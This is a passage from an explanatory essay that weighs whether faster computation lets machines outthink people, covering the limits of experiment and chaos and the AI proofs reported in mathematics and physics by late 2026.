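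The website replies that thought can often replace an experiment or find a quicker one. A fast thinker can run many crude tests at once and untangle the results, or build a device that works whichever theory is correct. Its main example is general relativity. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the Sun bends starlight, but careful physicists already had good reason to accept the theory because it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. (The website puts the wait at eight years. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so it was under four.)

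The example is favourable because Einstein could draw on centuries of precise astronomical records and a planet's orbit follows simple laws. By contrast, a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, and no amount of thought can reveal a drug's rare side effects if nobody has collected the data. Extra computation will therefore help less in fields where more of the work consists of waiting.

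The essay's last objection is that the world is too chaotic to predict, however clever the forecaster. As with exhaustive search, large improvements bring only small gains. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only twenty days. But this limit applies to people as well as machines, and a machine only needs to do better than people. Acting well also requires less foresight than the objection assumes. A pilot can't predict every gust but stays on course by correcting often, and a faster mind can correct more often.

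### Results in mathematics and physics

By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Yudkowsky and Soares's statement in their 2025 book that human researchers produced the big scientific breakthroughs is therefore now out of date for mathematics. In theoretical physics, AI systems could by then do well-defined research calculations that take an expert up to a day.

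Bremermann had named theorem proving as a task that speed alone would not solve, and these machines did not prove theorems by exhaustive search. In a year at 10^22 operations per second, a data centre could go through every combination of only about 98 yes-or-no choices, and a single line of a proof contains more than that. The machines succeeded because they had learned in training which steps were worth trying. Training supplied the heuristics that Bremermann called for, and it uses enormous amounts of computation.

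The hardware was far from any physical limit. The largest AI data centre, with hundreds of thousands of chips, performs about 10^-17 of the operations that the energy limit allows for one cool kilogram of matter. Machines can therefore outperform human experts at some intellectual tasks without any of the exotic technology that the strong version needs, which is good evidence for the modest form of premise 5.

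Mathematics and theoretical physics are also the subjects where the obstacles critics raise matter least. A machine can invent its own practice problems and often check its answers without a laboratory, and a proof does not depend on unpredictable events. Success in these subjects is weaker evidence about how a machine would do in medicine or politics, where it has to wait for events.

These results also do not show what a much larger machine could do. Developers change the hardware, training data and methods together from one generation of AI systems to the next, so a new proof does not show which change was responsible. A more direct test would be to give one unchanged system a hundred times as much computation, then ten thousand times as much, and count how many more open problems it solved at each step.
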